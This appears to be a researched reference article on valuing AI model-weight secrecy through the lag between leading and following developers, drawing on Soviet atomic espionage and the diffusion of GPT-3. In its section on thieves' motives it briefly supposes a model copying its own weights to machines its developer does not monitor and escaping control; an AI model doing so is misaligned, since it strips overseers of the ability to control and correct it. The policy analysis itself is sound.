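# Estimating the value of model-weight secrecy from the lag between leading and following AI developers

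## What secret model weights are and how a time lag puts a value on them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Anyone with the file that contains them and enough chips can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret. Guarding the file against a foreign intelligence service costs money and slows research, so anyone deciding how well to guard it would want to know what the secrecy is worth. Stolen weights have no open market, so they have no market price. A common substitute is the lag, the time between a leading developer first reaching some level of capability and a follower (any developer that gets there later) reaching the same level. By this reasoning, if followers need six months to catch up, secrecy gives the leader a six-month advantage.

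### Weights, training and running a model

A weight is a number that sets how strongly one part of a neural network acts on another. At the start of training the weights are arbitrary and the model produces gibberish. The developer's computers then feed it text, compare its guess at the next word with the actual next word, and adjust the weights to shrink the error a little. They repeat this an enormous number of times. A model has billions of weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Brundage guesses from public speculation that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has many trillions. He estimates that a model with one trillion weights would take up a few terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

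Training is the expensive part. In a study of how to protect weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) put the computation used to train GPT-4 at thousands of GPU-years. A GPU-year is the work one graphics chip does in a year. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The largest training run in 2017 cost only about $600,000, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced models.

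The weights no longer change when the model runs. Chips pass the user's words through them to produce a reply. This computation, called inference, costs little per answer. RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write. At that rate, the $78 million spent to train GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. According to RAND, the thief would also need only chips for inference and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

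A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps to itself. Customers send questions to the developer's machines and get answers back or, if the model is unreleased, only the developer's staff can use it. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, which is partly why the company could spot and ban people using Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development. With an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, anyone may download the weights, run them on their own hardware and alter them, including to remove the safeguards. (Open source means that the source code is public. Some models, including Kimi, are both open-weight and open source.) Publication can't be undone, and RAND observes that once a developer has put its weights online, guarding any particular copy has no value. Much the same is true of a closed model once somebody else publishes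 an open one that does everything equally well, so the value of keeping its weights secret depends on how long that takes.

### Weights, methods and outputs

"Stealing a model" can mean stealing its weights, stealing the methods that produced them, or copying its outputs.

Methods include the training recipe, the code, the choice of data and the architecture. They are hard to guard because they are small. Brundage points out that a researcher can remember an algorithmic idea and explain it in a sentence or two, and researchers change employers. RAND makes a similar point about architecture, which many more people in the company need to know. The weights are easier to guard because they fill a file of several terabytes, which almost nobody, even among the developer's own researchers, has to read directly. The developer can therefore cap the speed at which data leaves the data centre and inspect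 any large transfer. Brundage concludes that the weights are a good target for a major defensive effort, and suspects that protecting a large fraction of the algorithmic secrets would cost too much.

A rival that steals weights has a working model straight away but little idea how to build the next one, whereas a rival that steals methods can apply them to every later model but must still find the chips and train for months. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief might learn some of the methods by asking the stolen model, though, if the developer trained it on internal documents. Banerjee adds that a thief who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the methods too.

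Outputs are the answers that a closed model returns. A developer that sells access cannot hide them, though it can restrict who buys and how much. Outputs matter because other developers can use them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In a joint advisory on distillation (2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models and thereby shortening development times and lowering training costs. According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller and cheaper system, but it cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

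A lag does not show which of these secrets leaked, if any. Followers may narrow the gap with a developer whose weights never leaked because its methods did, because they trained their models on its model's answers, or because they had the same ideas independently. A short lag therefore doesn't prove that weight security was poor. Whatever its cause, a short lag makes the weights less valuable, since a thief gains little from stealing a model when an equally capable one will soon be free to download.

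### What an equal model costs and how long it takes

The obvious way to value a set of weights is by the cost of training an equal model. This suits a company that could get the staff and chips and is deciding whether to build or steal, because stealing saves it roughly the price of a training run. Brundage uses the same measure when he hopes for systems that cost much more to steal than to recreate. But this cost is hard to estimate. The quoted price of a training run leaves out the work that came before it, which is why Brundage distrusts the few million dollars cited for the reasoning model of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The cost of reaching a given capability also falls as methods improve, so a later thief would save less than the $78 million OpenAI reportedly paid for GPT-4.

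For a large state these sums are small. According to Brundage, Stuxnet, the computer attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost around a billion dollars, about five times the figure for Gemini Ultra. A government that will spend that much on one operation can pay for a training run if it has the chips and the people, but the spending can't make up for the months it has already gone without the model. In intelligence work and in war, a new capability is most useful while the other side lacks it or has no defence against it, so a state has good reason to measure the value of model weights in months.

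American officials measure their country's lead in AI in months. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, quotes David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". It also reports that, on dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier.

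*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, makes a much larger claim, that adversaries who steal weights "could erase potentially years of technological advantage". This is hard to reconcile with a lead of six to nine months, because a rival that would catch up within the year anyway cannot save several years just by stealing the weights. The claim could hold only if the lead were far longer than the one Sacks described or if the stolen model sped up the thief's own research.

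### An accounting in months

The accounting that follows is this reference's own, and it is deliberately simple. Call the counterfactual date the earliest date on which the thief would have had an equal model by any other route, whether by developing one, distilling one or downloading one that somebody else released. Then:

*time gained by theft = counterfactual date − date on which the thief has the stolen model running usefully*

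*value of the theft = time gained × extra benefit per month over the thief's next-best model*

If the subtraction gives a negative number, the thief has gained no time and the theft was pointless.

The lag between release dates can be shorter or longer than the time a thief gains by stealing the weights. Suppose a developer finishes a model in month 0 and releases it as a closed service in month 3, and an equally capable open-weight model appears in month 9. The lag between the releases is 6 months. A thief who copies the weights in month 1 and has them running in month 2 can use the model 7 months before the open-weight one appears. A thief who copies them on the day of release and needs two months to get them running gains only 4 months.

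The counterfactual date matters just as much. Suppose the thief could have distilled an equal model by month 7 from the service's answers after release, which is a generous assumption given how much distillation usually loses. Every gain would then shrink by up to two months, but the published lag between the closed and open models would still be six months.

| Weights stolen in | Model running in | Months gained if the open model of month 9 is the first equal | Months gained if the thief could distil an equal by month 7 |
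|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Month 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Month 3 | Month 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Month 7 | Month 9 | 0 | 0 |

If the stolen model is worth 10 units a month more than whatever the thief would otherwise use, and the open model of month 9 is the first to match it, the early thief gains 70 units and the release-day thief 40. A constant benefit is not very realistic, because the thief's next-best model keeps improving. If the advantage instead shrinks in a straight line from 10 units a month in month 2 to nothing in month 9, the early thief gains 35 units and the release-day thief only about 11. Waiting until release day then reduces the thief's gain by about two-thirds, compared with 43% when the benefit is constant.

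All this measures what the thief gains. The developer and its government may lose more, for instance if the theft gives away a military surprise, or less, if the thief uses the model in ways that harm neither.

A published lag can stand in for the time gained only on several assumptions:

- The theft happens on the day of release. Leading developers hold finished models back for weeks or months, and a lag between release dates leaves out the leader's share of that time.
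- The thief gets the model running at once, with enough chips to make it useful.
- The best public follower is also the thief's best alternative. A state with a capable laboratory of its own may have something better in private, and then the lag overstates the gain.
- Equal scores mean equal usefulness. An open model can match a closed one on a set of tests and still fail at the one task the thief cares about.
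- A month is worth the same at any time and to any thief. In fact its worth depends on the capability gap, the difference in score between the two models on a given date, and six months of fast progress leave a wider gap than six months of slow progress.
- Followers would have needed just as long if the leader had kept its model entirely out of sight. Most published lags concern models that the leader did release, so followers could query them, distil them, or at the least know that the thing was possible. Under complete secrecy they might have taken longer.
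- The lag behind the next model will resemble the lag behind the last one.

Some of these errors overstate the time that a theft would save and others understate it, so no fixed correction can convert a published lag into that time.

### What a thief would want the weights for

How much the months matter depends on what the thief wants. Banerjee's admittedly hasty list of seven motives includes two that are really reasons not to steal the weights. Selling public access to the stolen model would not be profitable, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to undercut OpenAI, and the developer of an unreleased model could release it and charge less. A rival would also learn little about how to do the research from the weights alone.

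That leaves five uses. A thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance, weapons development or bioterrorism. It could also sell the weights to another government. Banerjee considers a price of $100 million or more but then argues for a lower one, partly because the buyer gains little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Activists might publish the weights out of conviction, but a state would be unlikely to, since being found out would harm its diplomatic relations. The thief might be the model itself, copying its own weights to machines that its developer does not monitor. Finally, a thief might want a model that the developer has not yet released.

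The lag is almost no help in estimating the danger from a model that escapes its developer's control, because that danger remains after a follower catches up. The risk of misuse from stolen weights depends more on the lag. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, just as they can from a stolen one, so once an equally capable open-weight model is released, the stolen weights add nothing to what a bioterrorist could download.

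Time matters most for the unreleased model. In Banerjee's illustration, OpenAI uses a future GPT-8 internally to do AI research five times as fast, and a thief runs the same model in its own labs. Under the accounting above, if the thief gains 7 months and its next-best model gives no such boost, it does 35 months' worth of research in that time, 28 more than it would have done otherwise. This is one way to arrive at the "years" in *AI Security Priorities*. But the fivefold speedup is invented for the example, and the thief would need the chips and staff to use the model as well as OpenAI does. Banerjee suspects that early access may be worth much less for a model that does not speed up research.

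### The public record of weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, identified no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND (2024) had counted one leak, and possibly a second, that irretrievably released a model then among the world's best, referring to Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. The two statements are consistent if leaks are counted separately from thefts. A file that appears on the open internet ends the secrecy for everyone at once, so no single thief gains a head start.

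The closest thing to a public case since then came to light in November 2026. Fireworks AI, a Californian company whose platform other firms use to develop and run models, had suffered two break-ins in October. It discovered the first on 6 October, and on 24 October intruders came in through a compromised cloud provider and reached its development machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Fireworks at first saw no sign that anyone had touched its customers' models. In an updated notice on 9 November, it said the intruders had got at a few customers' access keys, fragments of datasets and unfinished model weights (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, also lists incomplete weights among the data, and UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying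 Bloomberg, describes them as "partially created" models.

So outsiders have now reached secret weights in a case that the victim itself has disclosed. But the weights belonged to customers of a service company, and no leading developer's finished model appears among them in any of these accounts. 杨 describes the gang as seeking access tokens, which it could resell to people who want to use large models at someone else's expense, so the weights do not seem to have been its main target.

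The lack of a confirmed theft from a leading developer is weak evidence that none has happened. A thief who wants to gain time has strong reason to keep the theft secret. Banerjee notes that if a state served a stolen model to the public, the original developer could recognise it, for example by using a secret passphrase it had trained the model to respond to. A state that runs the model in private gives no such sign, and the victim may never tell the public either, as Brundage remarks of hacked companies in general. Nor are developers' defences strong enough to rule out a theft. In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI stood at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale of security, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not verify the report.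 Until a theft from such a developer becomes public, outsiders cannot compare an estimate of the time gained with the time a thief actually gained.

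## How much time espionage saved the Soviet atomic programme

The best-documented theft of a leader's secret is from the 1940s, when Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project, the American, British and Canadian programme that built the first atomic bombs, passed its findings to Moscow. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a copy 49 months later, on 29 August 1949. Without the spies, the lag would have been longer by however much time they saved. Historians have read the Soviet documents and interviewed the scientists, yet their estimates of that time range from nothing to three years.

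### What the spies passed on

An atomic bomb needs at least a few kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and separating it out (enrichment) takes enormous plants. Reactors make plutonium from the more common uranium-238, and chemists then have to extract it from the used fuel. The simplest bomb design, the gun type, fires one piece of enriched uranium into another. This doesn't work with plutonium, which needs a harder design called implosion, in which explosives surrounding the plutonium core compress it.

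The first important document to reach Moscow was the MAUD report, a British study of July 1941 which concluded that about 25 pounds of enriched uranium would make a bomb. It arrived that October, according to the historian David Holloway (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), but nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who came to lead the Soviet project, first saw the report in late 1942. Detailed information on plutonium followed in 1943, according to *Trinity at Dubna* (Reed and Kramish, 1996), an account of a reunion of the Soviet programme's veterans.

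Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British mission, gave away the most. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, he worked in New York in 1944 on gaseous diffusion, which became the main American method of enrichment. From August 1944 until June 1946 he was at Los Alamos, where the bombs were designed and built. He described the implosion bomb in detail. He also reported that plutonium tends to undergo fission spontaneously, which Soviet physicists could not have discovered because they had no plutonium to test. Ted Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, also supplied the implosion design, so Moscow could check one account against the other. David Greenglass, a machinist, sketched the moulds for the explosives. The list may still be incomplete. Historians identified a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019,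 and were still waiting for files that would show what work he did, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019).

### Estimates of the time gained

Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the usual starting point, concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which puts the gain at two to three years. Holloway bases this on his judgement of how good Soviet science was, not on a model. The country had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry, and in 1941 two of its physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had used a paper published openly in Britain by Rudolf Peierls to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test, cites Holloway's book for a lower figure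 of "a year or two".

American officials had made similar guesses long before. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put the contribution of four suspects at 18 months "as a minimum". It reasoned that if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviets learned by the end of 1945, their own project would have been at least 18 months further on.

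The committee's method is a weak way to estimate when the Soviets would have tested a bomb without espionage. It reasoned that the Americans had built three kinds of enrichment plant before finding the best, and that the Soviets could skip the other two. Holloway says the Soviets pursued every method anyway after Hiroshima. They were also short of uranium, while the Americans had plenty. And one of the four suspects, Bruno Pontecorvo, may have told Moscow nothing until he fled there in 1950, a year after the test.

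Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), doubts that the spies saved any time, because the Soviets repeatedly checked everything they received. According to a Carnegie Corporation (1995) account of Holloway's book, Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of work and they did the research independently. Still, checking a design should usually take less time than inventing one, so the spies probably saved some time. Gordin accepts that the stolen material removed a great deal of uncertainty. Without it, the Soviets might have spent years on a design that failed.

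The participants had reputations to defend. In *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993), Khariton, the chief designer, rejects the claim that intelligence officers rather than physicists were responsible for the bomb. Vladimir Barkovsky is perhaps more persuasive. He had handled technical intelligence in London during the war and had every reason to exaggerate his own service's contribution, yet he said at the reunion that Reed and Kramish describe that intelligence had saved time but had not played the most important role.

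The one physical check on these estimates is the Soviet test of a bomb of their own design on 24 September 1951, almost 25 months after the test of the copy. That fits the earlier of Holloway's two dates, but it could mislead in either direction. The designers had learned from building the copy, so without it they might have needed longer. But they had chosen the American design because they were under pressure to be quick, and they might have finished their own sooner if they had worked on nothing else. A gun-type bomb, which needs no implosion, would not have come earlier either, because Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

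A gain of two years would have mattered a good deal to Stalin. Burr writes that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South. The invasion began in June 1950, before either of Holloway's estimated dates for a Soviet bomb without espionage.

### Uranium and plutonium as the bottleneck

A bomb needs a design and fissile material, so the first test cannot happen until both are ready. Stealing a design saves time only if the thief's own design would have been ready after the material.

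In August 1945 the Soviet leaders had about five tonnes of uranium and did not know where the rest would come from. By then, Khariton and a colleague had found a hidden store of uranium oxide in Germany, which Holloway puts at 100 tons and Reed and Kramish at 45 tonnes of uranium. Kurchatov estimated that the store saved a year on the first experimental reactor. That is about the same as the lower estimates of the time saved by all the atomic spies.

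The dates that Reed and Kramish give show what held up the bomb after that:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 December 1946 | The experimental reactor sustains a chain reaction |
| 10 June 1948 | The first production reactor starts, loaded with 150 tonnes of uranium |
| 22 December 1948 | The chemical plant receives its first used fuel, which yields 100 milligrams of plutonium |
| End of March 1949 | The first plutonium metal, 8.7 grams |
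| End of June 1949 | Enough plutonium for one bomb |
| 29 August 1949 | First test |

Soviet chemists expected their process to purify plutonium by a factor of a million, but the actual factor was 860, and they had to redevelop the process from scratch. By the time the programme had enough plutonium for a bomb, it had held the American design for about four years. It tested the bomb two months later. The stolen design saved no time if Soviet physicists could have finished their own implosion design by the summer of 1949, and 25 months if they would have needed until September 1951.

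The Soviets took 32 months to get from their first chain reaction to their first test, while the Americans took 31 and had to invent the bomb along the way. Barkovsky argued that this was because practical know-how is far harder to steal than scientific results. The Soviets had sources in the American plants, but the details of how to reprocess fuel, work the metal and fabricate the weapon were virtually impossible to steal. Espionage may still have saved time, because the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the west of the country, and the programme might have been much slower without help. Intelligence had also helped steer the programme towards plutonium, so it may have helped the Soviets obtain the material sooner, as well as the design.

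The Soviets also wasted much of their early access. Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority only on 20 August 1945, nearly four years after the MAUD report reached Moscow. In May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria had asked for only 400 more people for the main laboratory. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

### What the Americans made public

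The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most valuable fact, that a working atomic bomb could be built. Five days later the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. It left out the bomb's design but described the scale of the effort and the methods of producing fissile material. Soviet managers used it as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for the thousands of engineers they were drafting in. Liya Sokhina, a chemist who extracted plutonium for the first Soviet bomb, said at the reunion that both American secrets and the Smyth Report had helped.

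Holloway's date of 1951 or 1952 assumes that the Soviet Union had no spies but still knew about Hiroshima and had the Smyth Report. The two or three years that the spies saved therefore measure what espionage added to public information. If the Americans had somehow kept the bomb's existence secret, the Soviet project might have remained a modest laboratory effort for years. Complete secrecy would then have been worth much more than two or three years.

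### The American forecasts

CIA analysts did not allow for espionage when they forecast the first Soviet bomb, so their forecasts are a possible source for the date the Soviets would have tested one without it. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) and Burr give the main forecasts. The last column shows how long after the actual test each forecast date fell.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | First Soviet bomb expected | Error |
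|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | US intelligence | Between 1950 and 1953 | 4 to 52 months |
| 15 December 1947 | CIA | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 | 40 and 16 months |
| July 1948 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | 46 and 10 months |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 | 16 months |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | As in July 1948 | 46 and 10 months |
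| 20 September 1949 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953 | The test had taken place three weeks earlier |

Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told Congress that the error was only "a few months". It was that small only if counted from mid-1950. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum sent to the president under Hillenkoetter's name, had called that date only "remotely possible".

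Most of the error came from underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. The analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys, which showed little good ore in Soviet territory, even when better evidence contradicted them. In January 1947 an informant reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium from its ore. The United States made three to five tons a year. The Bitterfeld shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month, but the analysts decided that the Soviets could not have enough ore to use them. They also gave no weight to espionage, and Steury notes that they still gave it none in July 1950, months after Fuchs had gone to prison.

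The dates suggest that the analysts were right to use the American project as a timetable, although Steury also blames them for this. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had at best just started a small reactor, added the 31 months that the Americans had taken from that point, and got January 1950 as the earliest possible date. The reactor had in fact started in December 1946, and the same calculation from then gives early August 1949, within a month of the test. The analysts then put more trust in an estimate of mid-1953, which was based on a shortage of ore.

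Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that, outside the CIA, the people with the most secret information tended to expect the longest delays before a Soviet bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. The physicist Leo Szilard had said six. Groves knew that the Americans and their allies controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. He was right that material would be the main obstacle, but he did not foresee how much of the ruined Soviet economy Stalin would commandeer to overcome it.

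Mid-1953 is therefore a poor estimate of when the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb without espionage. Using it would attribute to espionage the whole gap of almost four years before that date, which is more than Holloway's highest figure, when much of the gap came from the analysts' mistake about uranium.

### From a bomb design to a file of weights

Gordin offers the episode as a warning to people who forecast advanced AI. Forecasters in the 1940s seldom said whether "having the bomb" meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, so the forecast could remain "five years" for years while referring to different milestones. Claims that one AI developer is some number of months behind another can have the same problem, because they depend on what counts as catching up.

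The Soviet case is a less reliable guide to the value of stolen weights. A bomb design resembles an AI developer's methods more than its weights, because the thief still has to do the expensive part. How much such a theft helps depends on whether the rival lacks ideas or industrial capacity, and by 1949 the Soviets were held up by plutonium production. On Holloway's dates, the lag would have been six or seven years without spies, and espionage cut it by between a third and a little over two-fifths. Someone who stole a new model's weights and had the chips to run them could remove nearly all of the lag for that model.

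## How long other developers took to match GPT-3

GPT-3 is a closed language model with 175 billion weights, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. The first careful study of how long others took to match it is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Ben Cottier researched it in 2022 using public sources and interviews or emails with about 30 experts. The study found that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had a better model, Gopher, after 7 months. Meta published OPT-175B, which was as good as GPT-3, after 23 months and let other researchers download the weights.

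### Seven months or twenty-three

The lags differ so much because DeepMind kept Gopher's weights secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-3's. OpenAI was 7 months ahead of its strongest rival, but anyone who could not train such a model had to wait until a developer publicly released the weights of one.

A state with a laboratory as good as DeepMind's would have gained at most 7 months by stealing GPT-3 on the day it was announced and running it at once. A criminal group that could not train a model of that size would have gained 23 months, and probably more. Meta gave the weights of OPT-175B only to researchers whose applications it approved. The model also barely qualified as equal to GPT-3, since its accuracy was about 2% worse on average across 14 tests, and Cottier later wrote that he probably would no longer class it as a successful replication. On 15 November 2022, he was 90% confident that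 nobody had yet put a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3 online for anyone to download. A thief who wanted all of GPT-3's abilities and could not pass as a researcher may therefore have gained more than 29 months.

The lags also depend on which events one counts between. The 7 months run from the announcement of GPT-3 to the end of Gopher's training, but DeepMind did not announce Gopher until a year after that. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 seven months before announcing it. Meta published OPT-175B about four months after training it. These dates give three lags for each follower, in months:

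| Follower | From announcement to announcement | From GPT-3's announcement to the end of the follower's training | From end of training to end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 19 | 7 | 14 |
| OPT-175B | 23 | 19 | 26 |

A thief who copied GPT-3 as soon as OpenAI had trained it would have been 14 months ahead of DeepMind. An outsider who relied on announcements would have put DeepMind 19 months behind OpenAI, even though DeepMind had already had the better model for a year.

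### How the capability spread

Cottier distinguishes four routes by which a developer can come to hold such a model, leaving aside leaks and espionage, which did not seem to have played a part:

- Open publication: the owner releases the weights.
- Replication: a follower trains a model of the same design from scratch and comes within 2% of the original's scores.
- Incremental research: a follower changes an existing method a little and gets a comparable or better model.
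- Multiple discovery: two groups reach the same result independently.

Nearly all the followers took the incremental route. Cottier counted nine models of GPT-3's class that developers built this way before OPT-175B, and none of those developers made the weights widely available. He knew of only two groups that tried to copy GPT-3 itself. Meta was one, and the other, a collective of independent researchers called EleutherAI, did not succeed. So few attempts are not surprising, since a laboratory that can copy GPT-3 will usually get more credit for beating it. The 23-month lag therefore depended on one company's decision to make a copy and share it.

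The main obstacle for followers was the cost of chips. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on computation for GPT-3's final training run, and $49 million including experiments and failed attempts. In a typical project of this kind, computation cost about 16 times as much as salaries. EleutherAI had free use of a cloud company's chips, but its best model was trained with only about a sixth as much computation as GPT-3.

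Engineers with the right experience were the next most serious shortage, and money could partly make up for it. Cottier thinks four people with two years' experience between them could have replicated GPT-3 by 2022 with about $10 million for computation, but that only the best three to seven laboratories in the world could have done so with $2 million.

Followers caught up much faster when a model was cheap to train. A reader of the study pointed out that developers with far fewer resources than OpenAI had soon matched its image generator DALL-E 2. Cottier replied with a rough calculation that Stable Diffusion, one of the rival models, was about 36 times cheaper to train than GPT-3.

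Publicity sped followers up most. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data, but according to Cottier they had not appreciated how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how predictably language models improve as they get larger. They learned this from OpenAI's announcement, much as Soviet physicists learned from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. Public interest rose sharply only seven or eight weeks after OpenAI published its deliberately dull paper, when people with early access began to show GPT-3 writing working code.

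Donated computing time ranked second, and free software for training large models ranked third. The software mattered more to weak groups than to strong ones. Cottier guesses that the lack of ready-made training code delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by two weeks.

### Secrecy about the model itself

OpenAI and DeepMind both held back their papers, apparently in part to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published four months sooner and DeepMind nine months sooner. He thinks both delays slowed followers significantly but does not estimate by how much.

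He estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing about GPT-3 or the research behind it, another developer would have taken about six months to make the same discovery, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. He also guesses that news of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's work by six months. If so, keeping quiet would have extended OpenAI's lead over DeepMind, counted from May 2020, from 7 months to about 13. Nearly half of that longer lead would have come from hiding the model's existence, which a developer cannot do once it sells access.

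All these figures treat lag as a measure of followers' ability, but some followers could have matched GPT-3 sooner and chose not to. Google took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3, with a model called PaLM. A former Google engineer told Cottier that laboratories like Google's clearly had the resources to build such a model even before OpenAI did, but that she could not say whether doing so would have been a priority. DeepMind, which has the same parent company, needed only 7 months, so most of the 11-month difference probably reflects how interested each laboratory was.

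Meta's project lasted only 78 days, so, given its publication date, it must have started about 16 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Meta had some reason to wait, because newer chips had made the job much cheaper, but the delay is weak evidence of how hard GPT-3 was to copy, since Meta wasn't yet trying. Other developers may also have matched GPT-3 earlier without announcing it. One commenter on the study guessed that Anthropic, whose founders had worked on GPT-3, had privately matched it by the middle of 2021.

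A thief who wants a model badly enough to steal it would probably have tried to build one otherwise. So if the public lag is long mainly because followers were not interested, it overstates what a capable thief would gain.

### Why catching up gets cheaper

A follower with a fixed budget can catch up even if nothing leaks, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. For example, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a model to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

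Their model has two steps. A developer invests *i* dollars, which buy *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) operations of computation. Those operations produce a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Together:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The function *f*ₕ improves as chips get cheaper or faster, and *f*ₐ improves as researchers find better training methods. Either improvement lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Either improvement also increases the performance developers can get from a given investment, which they call the performance effect.

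Suppose a capability appears only above a certain level of performance. The largest investor reaches that level first, then a company with a moderate budget, and eventually an individual. By the time the individual gets there, the largest investor has moved on to something better. Followers can therefore match each of the leader's models in turn without ever catching up.

The access effect brings forward the date by which the thief would have had a comparable model without the theft. The performance effect improves the thief's next-best model, which reduces what the theft is worth each month.

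Pilz and colleagues add several qualifications. On tasks with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, the leader cannot improve much and followers catch up. Leaders increase their spending faster than others do, which widens the gap. The simple model also assumes that everyone benefits from better methods, but leading developers now publish far fewer of theirs. OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Followers therefore have to find unpublished improvements themselves or hire someone who knows them.

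### How fast the cost falls

Estimates of how much the cost of reaching a given result falls each year vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses common estimates from the low end, in which each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation and better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. The estimate for better methods comes from a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, which found that the computation needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

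A newer estimate, based on the price of running open-weight models, is close to this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that the price of achieving a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, fell by a factor of 3.2 a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). Unadjusted prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but those declines also reflect hardware, pricing and the use of smaller models that cost more to train and less to run.

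Two analyses from December 2025 give much higher figures for training. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI compared models of similar capability released at different times. The computation needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but Epoch AI calls the method "quite unreliable" because it had so few models to compare. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates catch-up progress, the fall in the computation needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Despite the title, its median estimate is a factor of 16 a year. Its forecast for the following year is a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

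A critic replying to the post thought the figure was too high because later developers may train their models more directly for the tests, and the test questions may end up in the training data. Later models also more often reason at length before answering, and may use that extra computation to make up for less in training. The critic conceded that these objections did not apply to the part of the analysis based on models without such extra training.

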